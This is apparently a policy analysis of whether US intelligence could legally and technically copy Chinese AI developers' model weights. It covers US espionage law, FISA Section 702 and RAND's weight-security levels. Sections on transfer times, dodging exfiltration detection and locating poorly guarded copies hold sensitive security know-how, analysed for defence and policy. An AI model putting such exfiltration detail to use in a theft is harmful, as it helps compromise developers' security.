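According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at most three of the 12 were available by then. Two of the others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on August 7 and September 29, 2025.

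DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names, with a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and further versions of V3 through the end of the year. A partial explanation for the list is that data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into the last of these. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it by mid-2025, and either the list or the period is wrong. Two other names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match anything OpenAI has sold, though they are probably careless references to real models with similar names.

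DeepSeek's training records would show which data went into each version and when, so an analyst who had them would be less likely to make this mistake. Someone who had never seen the evidence could also have introduced the error later, while shortening a longer report. Still, the error makes the advisory look more like a summary of account logs than the product of a break-in at DeepSeek.

What the agencies wrote about DeepSeek's costs suggests the same thing. They call the company's well-known figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They took the figure from DeepSeek's technical report and do not give the real total. Someone with access to DeepSeek's accounts could have given a better number, unless publishing it would have exposed the source.

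### What officials have said about chips

US officials have made claims about Chinese developers' chips that could not have come from account logs. A senior official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest, which US export rules barred from China. In July Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used servers containing GB300s, an advanced version of the same chips. In CyberScoop's account of the claim, Moonshot had either newly acquired the servers or used them through Thailand.

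These claims are about what machines a company has and how it uses them, so they look more like the results of ordinary espionage than anything in the advisory does. The government could have learned about the chips from intercepted messages or an employee. But many parties handle a server on its way to China, and a manufacturer, a shipping company, a data center landlord or the Thai authorities could each have provided some of the information.

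Private researchers can learn a lot about Chinese AI data centers without secret access. In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a report on 207 of them, with their addresses, computing capacity and main backers (Washington Times, 2025). An intelligence agency could do at least as well. Knowing which building holds a developer's chips is a useful first step toward finding its weights, but copying them would take much more.

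I think the chip claims are modest evidence that US intelligence gets some information from Chinese developers or the people who supply them.

 They do not show which of these sources it used, and a supplier's invoice would be enough for most of them.

### Orders to collect

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government prioritize, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security. This is the clearest public evidence that the US government wants its intelligence agencies to look at companies like DeepSeek. The recommendation covers intelligence in general and does not mention taking weights. An agency could satisfy it by finding out how good a company's next model is and when it will be ready.

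The published orders of 2026 are mainly about protecting American models. In an April memo, Kratsios wrote that the White House planned to tell US AI companies about foreign attempts to distill their models, Security Management reported. The plan implies that the government expected to know things the companies didn't. Some of that information could come from spying, but much of it could be one company's evidence passed on to another. A presidential memorandum of June 5 then required agencies to partner with private companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global. Such partnerships would give the agencies more account logs, which makes it a little more plausible that the September advisory relied on company logs rather than spying.

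Orders to collect against a particular Chinese company would be secret, so their absence from the public record is little evidence that none exist. The Action Plan may also be a sign that US collection is weak, since officials have less need to call for intelligence when they already receive plenty of it.

### What Washington missed

The best evidence of poor US visibility into Chinese AI companies is still the surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, described it at a conference that June. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan called it a "jarring moment" for both OpenAI and the US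 government, according to The Washington Times.

OpenAI's estimate of the timing was therefore about right. What nobody expected was that a Chinese company would be the first to catch up.

The intelligence agencies could have corrected that assumption without hacking anyone. DeepSeek released a public preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, two months before the full version. Officials who were still surprised in January had probably not been paying much attention to the company, which is a much easier problem to fix than being unable to get into its network. In mid-2025, The Washington Times reported that policymakers were "slowly acknowledging a knowledge deficit" about private AI labs around the world. The Action Plan's recommendation on intelligence came out the same month.

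Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused another shock in July 2026. Axios reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed both models overall, so the estimates were less wrong than the headlines suggested.

This second surprise is weaker evidence of a gap in US intelligence. The government's public assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study with its British counterpart, covers a model that Moonshot had already released. If the NSA had learned in June how good K3 would be, it would not have told the public, and the estimates that reassured Washington would have been the same.

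## US law and policy on taking foreign technology

The US government's official position is that it spies on foreign companies to protect national security but does not steal trade secrets to help American companies compete. Under this policy, an agency's reason for taking a file matters more than the file's contents. Model weights are an awkward case because a military analyst, an NSA hacker and an American AI company could all use the same copy.

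US criminal law does little to stop intelligence agencies from taking foreign technology. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal trade secrets, but it exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, has a similar exemption for authorized intelligence work. Presidents set the main restrictions and can change them.

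### Where the rule comes from

In August 2013 an NSA spokesperson told *The Washington Post* that the Defense Department did not engage in economic espionage "in any domain, including cyber". *The Intercept* describes how news reports contradicted that denial by revealing that the NSA had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, the World Bank, and the European Union's antitrust commissioner, who was investigating Google, Microsoft and Intel.

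James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, offered a narrower denial that September. He acknowledged that the agencies collect economic and financial information, but said they don't steal foreign companies' trade secrets on behalf of American companies or give them intelligence "to enhance their international competitiveness or increase their bottom line" (The Washington Times, 2013).

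President Obama turned this into an order in January 2014. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), or Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), allowed the agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. Under a footnote, looking for sanctions violations or a foreign government's influence did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. So an agency could read a Chinese company's email to find out whether the company was buying smuggled chips or taking orders from Beijing.

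In September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a similar understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving its companies a competitive advantage. The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage. By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of violating the understanding.

The current rule is in President Biden's Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Federal Register, October 2022). The order keeps the ban on collecting trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies". It also requires any signals intelligence collection to serve at least one of twelve permitted objectives.

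Biden revoked most of PPD-28 on the same day, through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). One surviving part requires policymakers to weigh an operation's value against the damage if it became public. Exposure of a theft of weights could do considerable damage, since Washington complains so often about Chinese theft.

The NSA repeated the ban in a binding internal policy, which appears in The Intercept's *June 2023 NSA Internal Directives for SIGINT* (2023). Officials may depart from the policy in an emergency, but they must tell the agency's director and general counsel as soon as possible. An emergency seems unlikely to require helping an American company win customers.

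| Rule | Kind of rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clapper's statement, 2013 | Public description of policy | Never binding |
| PPD-28, 2014 | Presidential order to the agencies | Mostly revoked, including the trade-secrets rule |
| Obama-Xi understanding, 2015 | Political promise between governments | Never legally binding; no known formal withdrawal |
| Executive Order 14086, 2022 | Presidential order to the agencies | Apparently in force |
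| NSA internal policy, 2023 | Agency policy carrying out the 2022 order | No known replacement |

Executive Order 14086 is probably still in force. PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), a staff report from the federal privacy watchdog, examined how the agencies were carrying out the order. The order also underpins an agreement that lets companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft noted in mid-2026 that the agreement was still formally in force. Revoking the order would put the agreement at risk, and American technology companies could lose a lot of business.

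However, the agreement is about personal data, so a president might be able to drop the sentence on trade secrets without endangering the agreement. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, privacy advocates call the American commitments fragile because they rest on executive orders, which a president can revoke without asking Congress.

A president might not have to tell the public about a change to these rules. The order allows the president to add permitted objectives in secret if publishing them would endanger national security. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed that Justice Department lawyers thought a president could depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. The published text is therefore a better guide to what the NSA may do routinely than to what it may do in a case the president cares about.

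### Four reasons for copying weights

If the NSA had access to an unreleased model at Moonshot AI, US law and policy would allow it to copy the weights for some purposes but not others.

The rules allow the NSA to copy weights to judge a military threat. The permitted objectives include protecting against foreign military capabilities and assessing foreign organizations that pose a current or potential threat to national security. The NSA would not have to show that Moonshot works for the Chinese government, although that would help. It would have to show that copying the weights was proportionate and necessary to advance an official intelligence priority. The AI Action Plan suggests that such a priority exists. The NSA would also have to consider less intrusive sources first. The case for stealing a model would be weak if anyone could test it on Moonshot's website, but it would be stronger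 for an unreleased model, which nobody outside the company can test.

Copying weights to look for flaws is probably allowed too. Someone who has the weights can look for ways to trick the model, which would be useful if the Chinese military relied on it. The order permits collection to protect against cyber threats, and to improve the agencies' own capabilities as long as those capabilities serve another permitted objective. The NSA had a similar reason for taking source code from Huawei in Shotgiant.

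The rules are less clear about running the model inside the government. The ban on helping American companies doesn't cover an agency's own use, but the order authorizes collecting trade secrets only to protect national security. The NSA could probably meet that test if it used a stolen model to find software flaws or sort intercepted messages. A civilian department that wanted to save money on AI subscriptions could not, and it would be taking business from an American company.

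Contractors make this case harder because private companies build and run many of the government's computer systems, and one of them might operate the stolen model. Its engineers would learn things about the model that could help their employer, even if nobody planned it.

The rules forbid the NSA from copying weights to give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a commercial advantage. A determined government lawyer might still find ways around the ban. The trade-secrets rule applies to the agency's purpose at the time of collection. If the NSA took the weights to assess a threat, and an official later suggested showing them to Anthropic, the agency could say that it hadn't collected them for Anthropic's benefit. Clapper's promise also covered giving companies what the agency had collected, but it wasn't legally binding.

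The other way to get around the ban would be to argue that American leadership in AI is a matter of national security. Keeping Anthropic ahead of Moonshot would then protect the country, and Anthropic's profits would be a side effect. This argument is too broad, because officials could make it about semiconductors, aircraft or almost any other important industry, and the ban would then forbid almost nothing. But officials would judge the argument in secret. A civil liberties officer assesses whether each intelligence priority respects the ban, and the Director of National Intelligence can disagree with that assessment, as long as the president sees both views. Moonshot would have practically no way to challenge the result.

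Warning a company about a theft is much easier to defend than giving it a competitor's weights. If the NSA found Claude's answers in Moonshot's training data, telling Anthropic would help it protect its own product. The White House plans to give American developers this kind of warning about foreign distillation attempts.

The ban may not cover weights at all. PPD-28 generally applied only to signals intelligence activities meant to collect communications or information about communications, and the NSA's 2023 policy keeps the same scope. A file of weights on a server is arguably neither. But the ban specifically mentions trade secrets, which suggests that its drafters meant it to cover more than email. Outsiders don't know which reading the NSA's lawyers prefer.

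The order covers only signals intelligence, but Clapper's promise referred to all of the country's "foreign intelligence capabilities", so only the promise covers a CIA officer who recruits a Moonshot employee to copy the weights.

### A plan for losing the technological lead

The strongest document against the official position is the *Quadrennial Intelligence Review Final Report, 2009* (The Intercept, 2014), a secret planning report, leaked by Snowden, about what American intelligence agencies might need in 2025. The Director of National Intelligence's own office produced it four years before Clapper's statement.

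The planners imagined four possible futures and came up with six concepts for dealing with them. They called three of these "safe bets", because they would be critical in every future. The other three, including "Technology Acquisition by All Means", were "strategic hedges", which would be critical in only one or two. The planners recommended that agencies experiment with the hedges and consider starting on the slowest parts, while watching events to see whether to do more.

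This hedge was for a world in which the United States had lost its technological edge. In one scenario, a hostile bloc of countries denied Americans access to important new technologies. In another, foreign multinational companies overtook American ones. The planners feared that the disadvantage could become permanent in fields such as energy, medicine and information technology. The report discusses AI elsewhere, but as a tool for American analysts.

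The planners proposed to combine open sources with "clandestine penetration", both physical and cyber. The agencies would search journals and patents for early signs of a breakthrough. American students and professors might report scraps of unpublished information that could be revealing when combined. The agencies would recruit people inside state-supported research centers and give them equipment for getting data out. The agencies would also plant software and sensors in products used by foreign researchers, and break into the internal networks of research organizations.

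In one example in the report, India and Russia are secretly working together on high-temperature superconductors. American intelligence discovers the partnership, tries to break it up, and conducts cyber operations against research facilities in both countries. The last step is to consider whether and how American companies could use what the agencies have learned.

The Intercept argued that the report contemplated exactly what Clapper had denied, which is nearly right. Assessing whether stolen research would be useful to American companies isn't the same as giving it to them, but the assessment would have little point if sharing it were ruled out.

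Jeffrey Anchukaitis, a spokesman for the Director's office, told The Intercept that the United States does not steal corporate information to increase the profits of private American companies. He said that agencies regularly run exercises about possible futures, and that the report was not "a reflection of current policy or operations".

The text mostly supports this response. It describes no past industrial espionage, and the planners wrote that their scenarios were illustrative, not predictive. They also noted that the agencies might have to adapt their legal and policy framework, which suggests the agencies were not already ignoring it. The report predates both PPD-28 and Executive Order 14086, so it can't show how the agencies interpret either one.

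Still, it shows that in 2009 intelligence planners could propose stealing foreign research and consider its value to American industry. The report was secret, so they weren't trying to frighten anyone. Part of the future they imagined has come closer. China had not overtaken the United States in AI by 2025, but Kimi K3 got near enough in 2026 to alarm Washington. If a Chinese company took a clear lead, officials might well want something like this plan, and they would have a reason to change the rule about helping American companies.

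Another passage in the report is more relevant to stealing weights, though it isn't about helping industry. Under one of the safe bets, the planners wrote that American officers and their sources would need to move data out undetected, sometimes from inside companies with "great technical prowess" and strong security. A leading Chinese AI developer fits that description. The planners thought the agencies would need this ability, but the report is no evidence that the agencies acquired it.

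### Is the distinction hairsplitting?

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who held a senior Justice Department post under George W. Bush, criticized the official distinction when the Huawei operation became public. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) called American claims not to steal intellectual property to help US firms "self-serving hairsplitting". When the Justice Department charged five Chinese government employees with spying on American companies two months later, Goldsmith wrote that the accusations sounded a lot like what the United States does to foreign firms.

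The distinction is self-serving. American companies already led in many technologies, so the United States gave up little by banning theft on behalf of companies, while China was trying to catch up and had much more to gain from such theft.

American companies can also benefit from spying that respects the ban. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged in *The Wall Street Journal* that the United States had spied on European companies, and said it did so to catch them paying bribes. He said the US government complained to the governments whose officials were taking the bribes and did not tell the American competitors. But if a European company lost a contract as a result, an American one might still have won it.

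The best reply to Goldsmith is that the victim has good reason to care how its stolen secrets are used. The NSA's theft exposed Huawei and its customers to spying, but Huawei did not also have to compete with American routers built from its own code. A ban on passing secrets to competitors protects foreign companies from that kind of competition, even if it doesn't protect them from spying.

Some evidence also suggests that the agencies have kept to the ban. If the NSA regularly gave trade secrets to American companies, many engineers and executives outside the government would have to know, and some would probably have talked. The Intercept had access to Snowden's documents and was eager to prove the government wrong. It would surely have cited a real case if it had found one, but its main evidence on this point was a hypothetical operation against India and Russia.

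The reply is weaker for weights than for source code. The NSA had little reason to use Huawei's code to compete with Huawei, but it could run a stolen model itself, and a contractor or an American developer could run the same file. Permitted and forbidden spying would then differ almost only in the purpose of the theft, which outsiders could not check.

### Chinese models on American servers

US agencies might be able to get Chinese weights without hacking anyone. Chinese developers rent computing power abroad, partly because American export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. If they rent it from an American company, the US government may be able to make that company hand over a customer's data.

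The relevant law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes it as allowing the government to surveil foreigners outside the United States without warrants and to compel American companies to help. A special court approves the procedures once a year but doesn't approve individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

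Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection would continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they run out. The court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until about March 17, 2027, and American companies still have to comply. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill.

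If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A private company like Moonshot might not qualify as either. In June two senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might authorize more spying abroad, but it probably couldn't force an unwilling American company to cooperate.

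Chinese organizations have used American cloud companies. In August 2024 Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese entities sought restricted American technology or cloud services, and four of them named Amazon. Shenzhen University used a Chinese middleman to get an Amazon account with access to advanced Nvidia chips, but the roughly $28,000 it spent is too little to train a leading model. ByteDance is a more relevant example because it is a major AI developer. The Information reported in 2024 that it was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

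More recent cases are mostly in Southeast Asia. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to build a model there and take it home. That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies, while DeepSeek trained its models in China. The US government's July 2026 claims about Moonshot's chips also involved Thailand.

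However, a Malaysian or Singaporean landlord with no American business could ignore a Section 702 order. US intelligence would then have to hack it, recruit one of its employees or ask the local government for help.

If an American company holds the weights, US intelligence could plausibly obtain them under Section 702. FISA counts corporations as "persons", so a Chinese developer can be a target. The law's definition of a provider includes companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, such as cloud companies. The weights would also have to contain foreign intelligence information, which includes information about a foreign country that relates to US national security. Officials could easily make that case for a Chinese model that was good at hacking.

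The law also covers stored data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the content that a FISA order can require. A file of weights is much bigger than a phone backup, but the difference may not matter legally. The NSA's policy forbids bulk collection under Section 702, but "bulk" means collecting without selecting particular targets, so taking one enormous file from one chosen customer would not count.

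No published court decision seems to deal with model weights, and an attempt to get them under Section 702 could fail for several reasons. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as authority for domestic surveillance, so it less clearly covers an American company's data center in Malaysia than one in Virginia. If the Chinese developer rents through a subsidiary incorporated in the United States, that subsidiary is normally a US person, which the agencies can't target under Section 702. The court's March 2026 order is secret, so outsiders don't know whether its approved subjects include AI companies.

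Encryption could be a more practical obstacle, because a cloud company can't hand over readable weights if only the customer has the key. Ordinarily a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which might let the company copy them. But some recent Nvidia chips can hide the decrypted copy even from the machine's owner.

American cloud companies would probably dislike such an order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models, so they would be giving a competitor's model weights to the government, and foreign customers might leave if they found out. A company can challenge an order before the surveillance court, but the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys. Handing over the weights without an order would be riskier, because customers can sue providers that improperly disclose their communications or records. The NSA's ban on seeking commercial advantage also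 applies to Section 702, so the government could not lawfully use that law to give Google access to Alibaba's models.

Section 702 might also cover the code that MiniMax's engineers sent to Anthropic when they used Claude Code. If Anthropic counts as a provider, which seems likely, the government could order it to hand over any stored data that a particular engineer in China had sent it. This could give the agencies parts of a Chinese developer's software, but not its model weights.

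US intelligence probably has few opportunities to get the weights of the best Chinese models through American cloud providers. DeepSeek appears to be out of reach this way because it trains in China, and no public report shows any Chinese developer keeping its best unreleased model with an American provider in 2026. ByteDance's deal with Oracle shows that a Chinese developer may accept the risk of using one when it needs the chips badly enough.

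## Whether access to a network would yield the model weights

The public record of American hacking in China includes thefts of email and source code, but not of model weights. We therefore have to rely on estimates and tests to judge whether an intruder who had reached email and source code could also take the weights. The most useful estimates come from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which assesses what defenses an AI developer would need against attackers of different strengths.

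### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six information security specialists from national security agencies and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. With their help, it sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and defined five matching security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop attacks of the corresponding class and weaker ones.

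| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, records of who had access |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
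| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users |

The classes describe operations rather than the organizations that run them. RAND says the top cyber-capable states can run class 4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while class 5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The NSA could therefore run either class of operation against Moonshot AI, and a developer at level 4 would probably stop a class 4 operation but not a class 5 one. The Huawei operation, which involved the White House and the FBI, looks more like class 5.

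In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practices alone could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. If that is still true, no developer in China or anywhere else can count on keeping its weights from the NSA once the agency makes them a top priority.

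But a developer below level 5 might still stop the NSA. The attackers could make a mistake, or an alert engineer could notice something odd. RAND's experts also disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about any others. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a class 5 operation. RAND's view of what a top agency can do is a compromise between these positions.

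The study also lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and scores how feasible each is for each class of attacker. Eight are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A high score therefore means that the NSA could probably take one step, whereas a theft needs several steps in a row, against a company that may be better protected.

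However, RAND gives good reasons to think its scores are too low for states. Capable states probably have methods that the experts had never heard of. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of any reported American theft of Chinese weights therefore does not show that none has happened.

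Later work has mostly extended the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to research know-how, listing 44 methods of attack instead of 38. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for data centers at level 5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to bring American AI to that level, which suggests that developers have not yet reached it.

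### What carries over to China

RAND mainly considered American developers facing foreign spies. Most of its technical advice applies anywhere, since a badly configured server is as easy to break into in Hangzhou as in San Francisco. But a few things change when the developer is Chinese and the spies are American.

Chinese developers benefit from their location. RAND's list of methods for stealing weights includes armed break-ins and planting devices inside a building, which are much riskier for American agents in Beijing than for Chinese agents at home. RAND warns that developers have a much harder time protecting their weights from their own government's intelligence service. DeepSeek, which trains in China, does not have that problem with the NSA. A Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad gives up some of this advantage.

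Suppliers are a bigger problem for Chinese developers. At level 5, RAND wants developers to make their own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source, and an American chip designer is hardly that for a Chinese company. Smuggled chips are riskier still, because a server that passes through several middlemen can be tampered with at each step, and the buyer can't easily ask the manufacturer to inspect it. If DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did use smuggled Nvidia hardware, as US officials have claimed or implied, they took a security risk as well as a legal one.

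Chinese developers may also have less reason to protect their weights. As RAND notes, there is no point in protecting copies of a model that anyone can download. A company that expects to publish its new model in a few months will find it hard to justify measures that slow its researchers every day. It could guard its one or two unpublished models very closely, which would be cheaper than guarding everything. But security habits are hard to adopt for just one project, so I would guess that publishing models makes most developers more relaxed about security.

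### How long the transfer would take

A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An intruder who could send data out of the network at a steady 10 megabits a second would need about nine days to move it. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take about 22 hours. Many home internet connections are faster than that.

Some Chinese models are larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it would fill 2.8 terabytes. Developers can store a finished model at about half a byte per weight, which loses some quality but would halve the times in the last row of this table.

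| What the intruder takes | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 megabits | At 100 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB, the amount China accused the NSA of taking nationwide | 13 days | 31 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 TB, a trillion-weight model | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 2.8 TB, Kimi K3 at one byte per weight | 259 days | 26 days | 62 hours |

The 140 gigabytes would be only 14 percent of a trillion-weight model and 5 percent of K3. At their average pace, the hackers who allegedly took 6.2 gigabytes from the Chinese encryption supplier would have needed roughly 27 to 40 years to take a terabyte. But they probably took only the files they wanted, so the average doesn't show how fast they could have taken data.

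Transfer speed matters more when a model's weights won't stay secret for long. Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights 11 days after it launched the model. A thief who started copying them on launch day at 10 megabits a second would have been less than halfway through by the planned release. To get much benefit, the thief would have to be inside the network well before the launch.

The size of the weights would not protect them from someone who can walk out with the file. A portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold a terabyte, and the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 carried 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases. US intelligence would still have to recruit an employee with access to the weights and get the drive past the developer's guards.

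### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table assumes that the intruder has already found the weights, can read them and can keep sending data without being stopped. Any of these could be harder than the transfer itself.

**Finding the right machine.** The weights of a model in use are seldom in one place. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect them, each of which may need its own copy: training, research, the company's own use, service to the public, and customers' machines. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, but that this would probably end as they moved the weights entirely into data centers. An intruder needs only the worst-protected copy, which could be a backup of the kind NightEagle reportedly looked for.

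An unreleased model is harder to find because it doesn't have to serve the public. But researchers have to test it, other teams want to try it, and engineers have to prepare it for launch, so the number of copies probably grows as the launch approaches.

**Reading the file.** A stolen copy of an encrypted file is useless without the key. RAND recommends at least some encryption from level 1 and a dedicated key-management system from level 2. However, an intruder who controls a machine running the model may be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory. A very large model is spread across several machines, so the thief would have to collect the pieces and reassemble them. At one byte per weight, K3 would need at least 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

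RAND's experts were unusually united in recommending confidential computing, which some recent Nvidia chips use to hide decrypted data even from a machine's owner. In mid-2024 RAND considered it promising but not ready for everyday use with large models. Confidential computing would make theft much harder if a developer set it up correctly.

**Avoiding notice.** Ten megabits a second is about what two high-definition video streams use, so nobody would notice it in the total traffic of a company that serves millions of people. But the servers that hold an unreleased model should send almost nothing to the internet, so a steady flow of data from one of them ought to stand out. An intruder could first copy the file to a busier machine inside the company, but someone could notice that large transfer too.

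A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model writing a million English words a minute would send out less than one megabit a second, so the developer could set the limit near that speed and still let people use the model. At that speed, a thief would need three months to take a trillion-weight model, even if nobody else were using the connection. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits of this kind at level 4.

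Its experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides may be right about different machines. A limit causes little trouble on a server that only answers questions, but much more on a training cluster, where engineers move enormous files between machines and sometimes between data centers. Each legitimate terabyte transfer also makes the next one look more normal. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia and sends it home over the internet has to make the same kind of transfer that a thief would.

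### DeepSeek's open database

The best public evidence about a Chinese AI developer's security concerns a lapse at DeepSeek. In January 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked which of its systems they could reach from the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password (Fortune, 2025).

The database held more than a million lines of logs, some as recent as that month. They contained users' chats, secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other, and details of how DeepSeek's internal services worked. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Depending on how DeepSeek had set it up, an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and other files from the server. Wiz did not try to read them, for ethical reasons, and DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz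 reported the problem.

Wiz doesn't mention any model weights. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best-known models, and a company may neglect a log server while guarding its unreleased models carefully. But DeepSeek made a very basic mistake on a machine that faced the whole internet. RAND describes level 2 as mostly a matter of applying standard practices everywhere, so DeepSeek had probably not reached level 2 across the company.

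The keys and internal details matter most for judging whether someone could have taken the weights, because an intruder could have used them to look for a way into other machines. The NSA could have started just by looking at DeepSeek's servers in the right weeks, without knowing a secret flaw or bribing an employee. It is unclear how much more access this would have given the agency.

This evidence is nearly two years old and comes from a hectic month at a small company. Larger and richer organizations make bad mistakes too, and RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among those that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. DeepSeek had good reason to improve its security after January 2025. It fixed the database, but outsiders can't see how it now stores its next model.

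### The supercomputer in Tianjin

On February 6, 2026, an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples of data on Telegram. It said the data came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a state-run facility with more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. The full collection was supposedly larger than 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. Yee's CNN story *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reports that the sellers wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars for the full collection.

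Marc Hofer, a security researcher, contacted someone who claimed to be the hacker. This person said they had got in through a compromised VPN, a service that lets people connect to a network from outside, and had copied the data over about six months, an average of about 5 gigabits a second. At that speed, copying a trillion-weight model would take less than half an hour. If this account is true, the center failed to notice the copying of as much data as 10,000 such models contain.

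Dakota Cary of SentinelOne, who has criticized Beijing's hacking accusations, reviewed the samples and thought they were what he would expect from a supercomputing center. Other experts told CNN that the leak seemed genuine. CNN could not verify where the data came from or the hacker's account of how it got out.

The samples are fairly good evidence that someone broke in, but almost no evidence of how much data they stole, since anyone who had stolen a single terabyte could have posted the same files. Storing 10 petabytes would also take 500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which would probably cost more than $100,000, a substantial part of what the sellers hoped to earn. A thief interested in money would have done better to copy only the most valuable files. The break-in probably happened, but the 10 petabytes may well be an exaggeration. Still, even 1 percent of that amount would be as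 much data as 100 models with a trillion weights each.

According to Cary, the hacker's method was not especially sophisticated. Pulling data to many servers at once made each transfer smaller and less likely to set off an alarm. The same approach could work against an AI developer, but perhaps not as well. Thousands of outside clients download large results from a supercomputing center, so heavy outgoing traffic is normal there. The machines that hold an unreleased model should have only a few dozen users, almost all of them inside the company.

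Cary told CNN that China has long had poor cybersecurity across many industries and organizations. The best-known example is a database that apparently held personal information on up to a billion Chinese citizens and was open to the internet for more than a year. This record makes it more likely that an average Chinese company has weak defenses, but it is less relevant to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which run some of the world's largest cloud services and have much more experience than average.

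### Are the defenses improving?

Chinese officials know about the problem. A 2025 national security white paper prioritized "robust security barriers for the network, data, and AI sectors," according to CNN. The government also requires AI services for the public to pass a security review before launch, according to Martin. In September 2026, the internet regulator released a new version of its guidelines on AI risks. But these guidelines focus on AI agents, robots and loss of control, which have little to do with whether a foreign agency can copy model weights.

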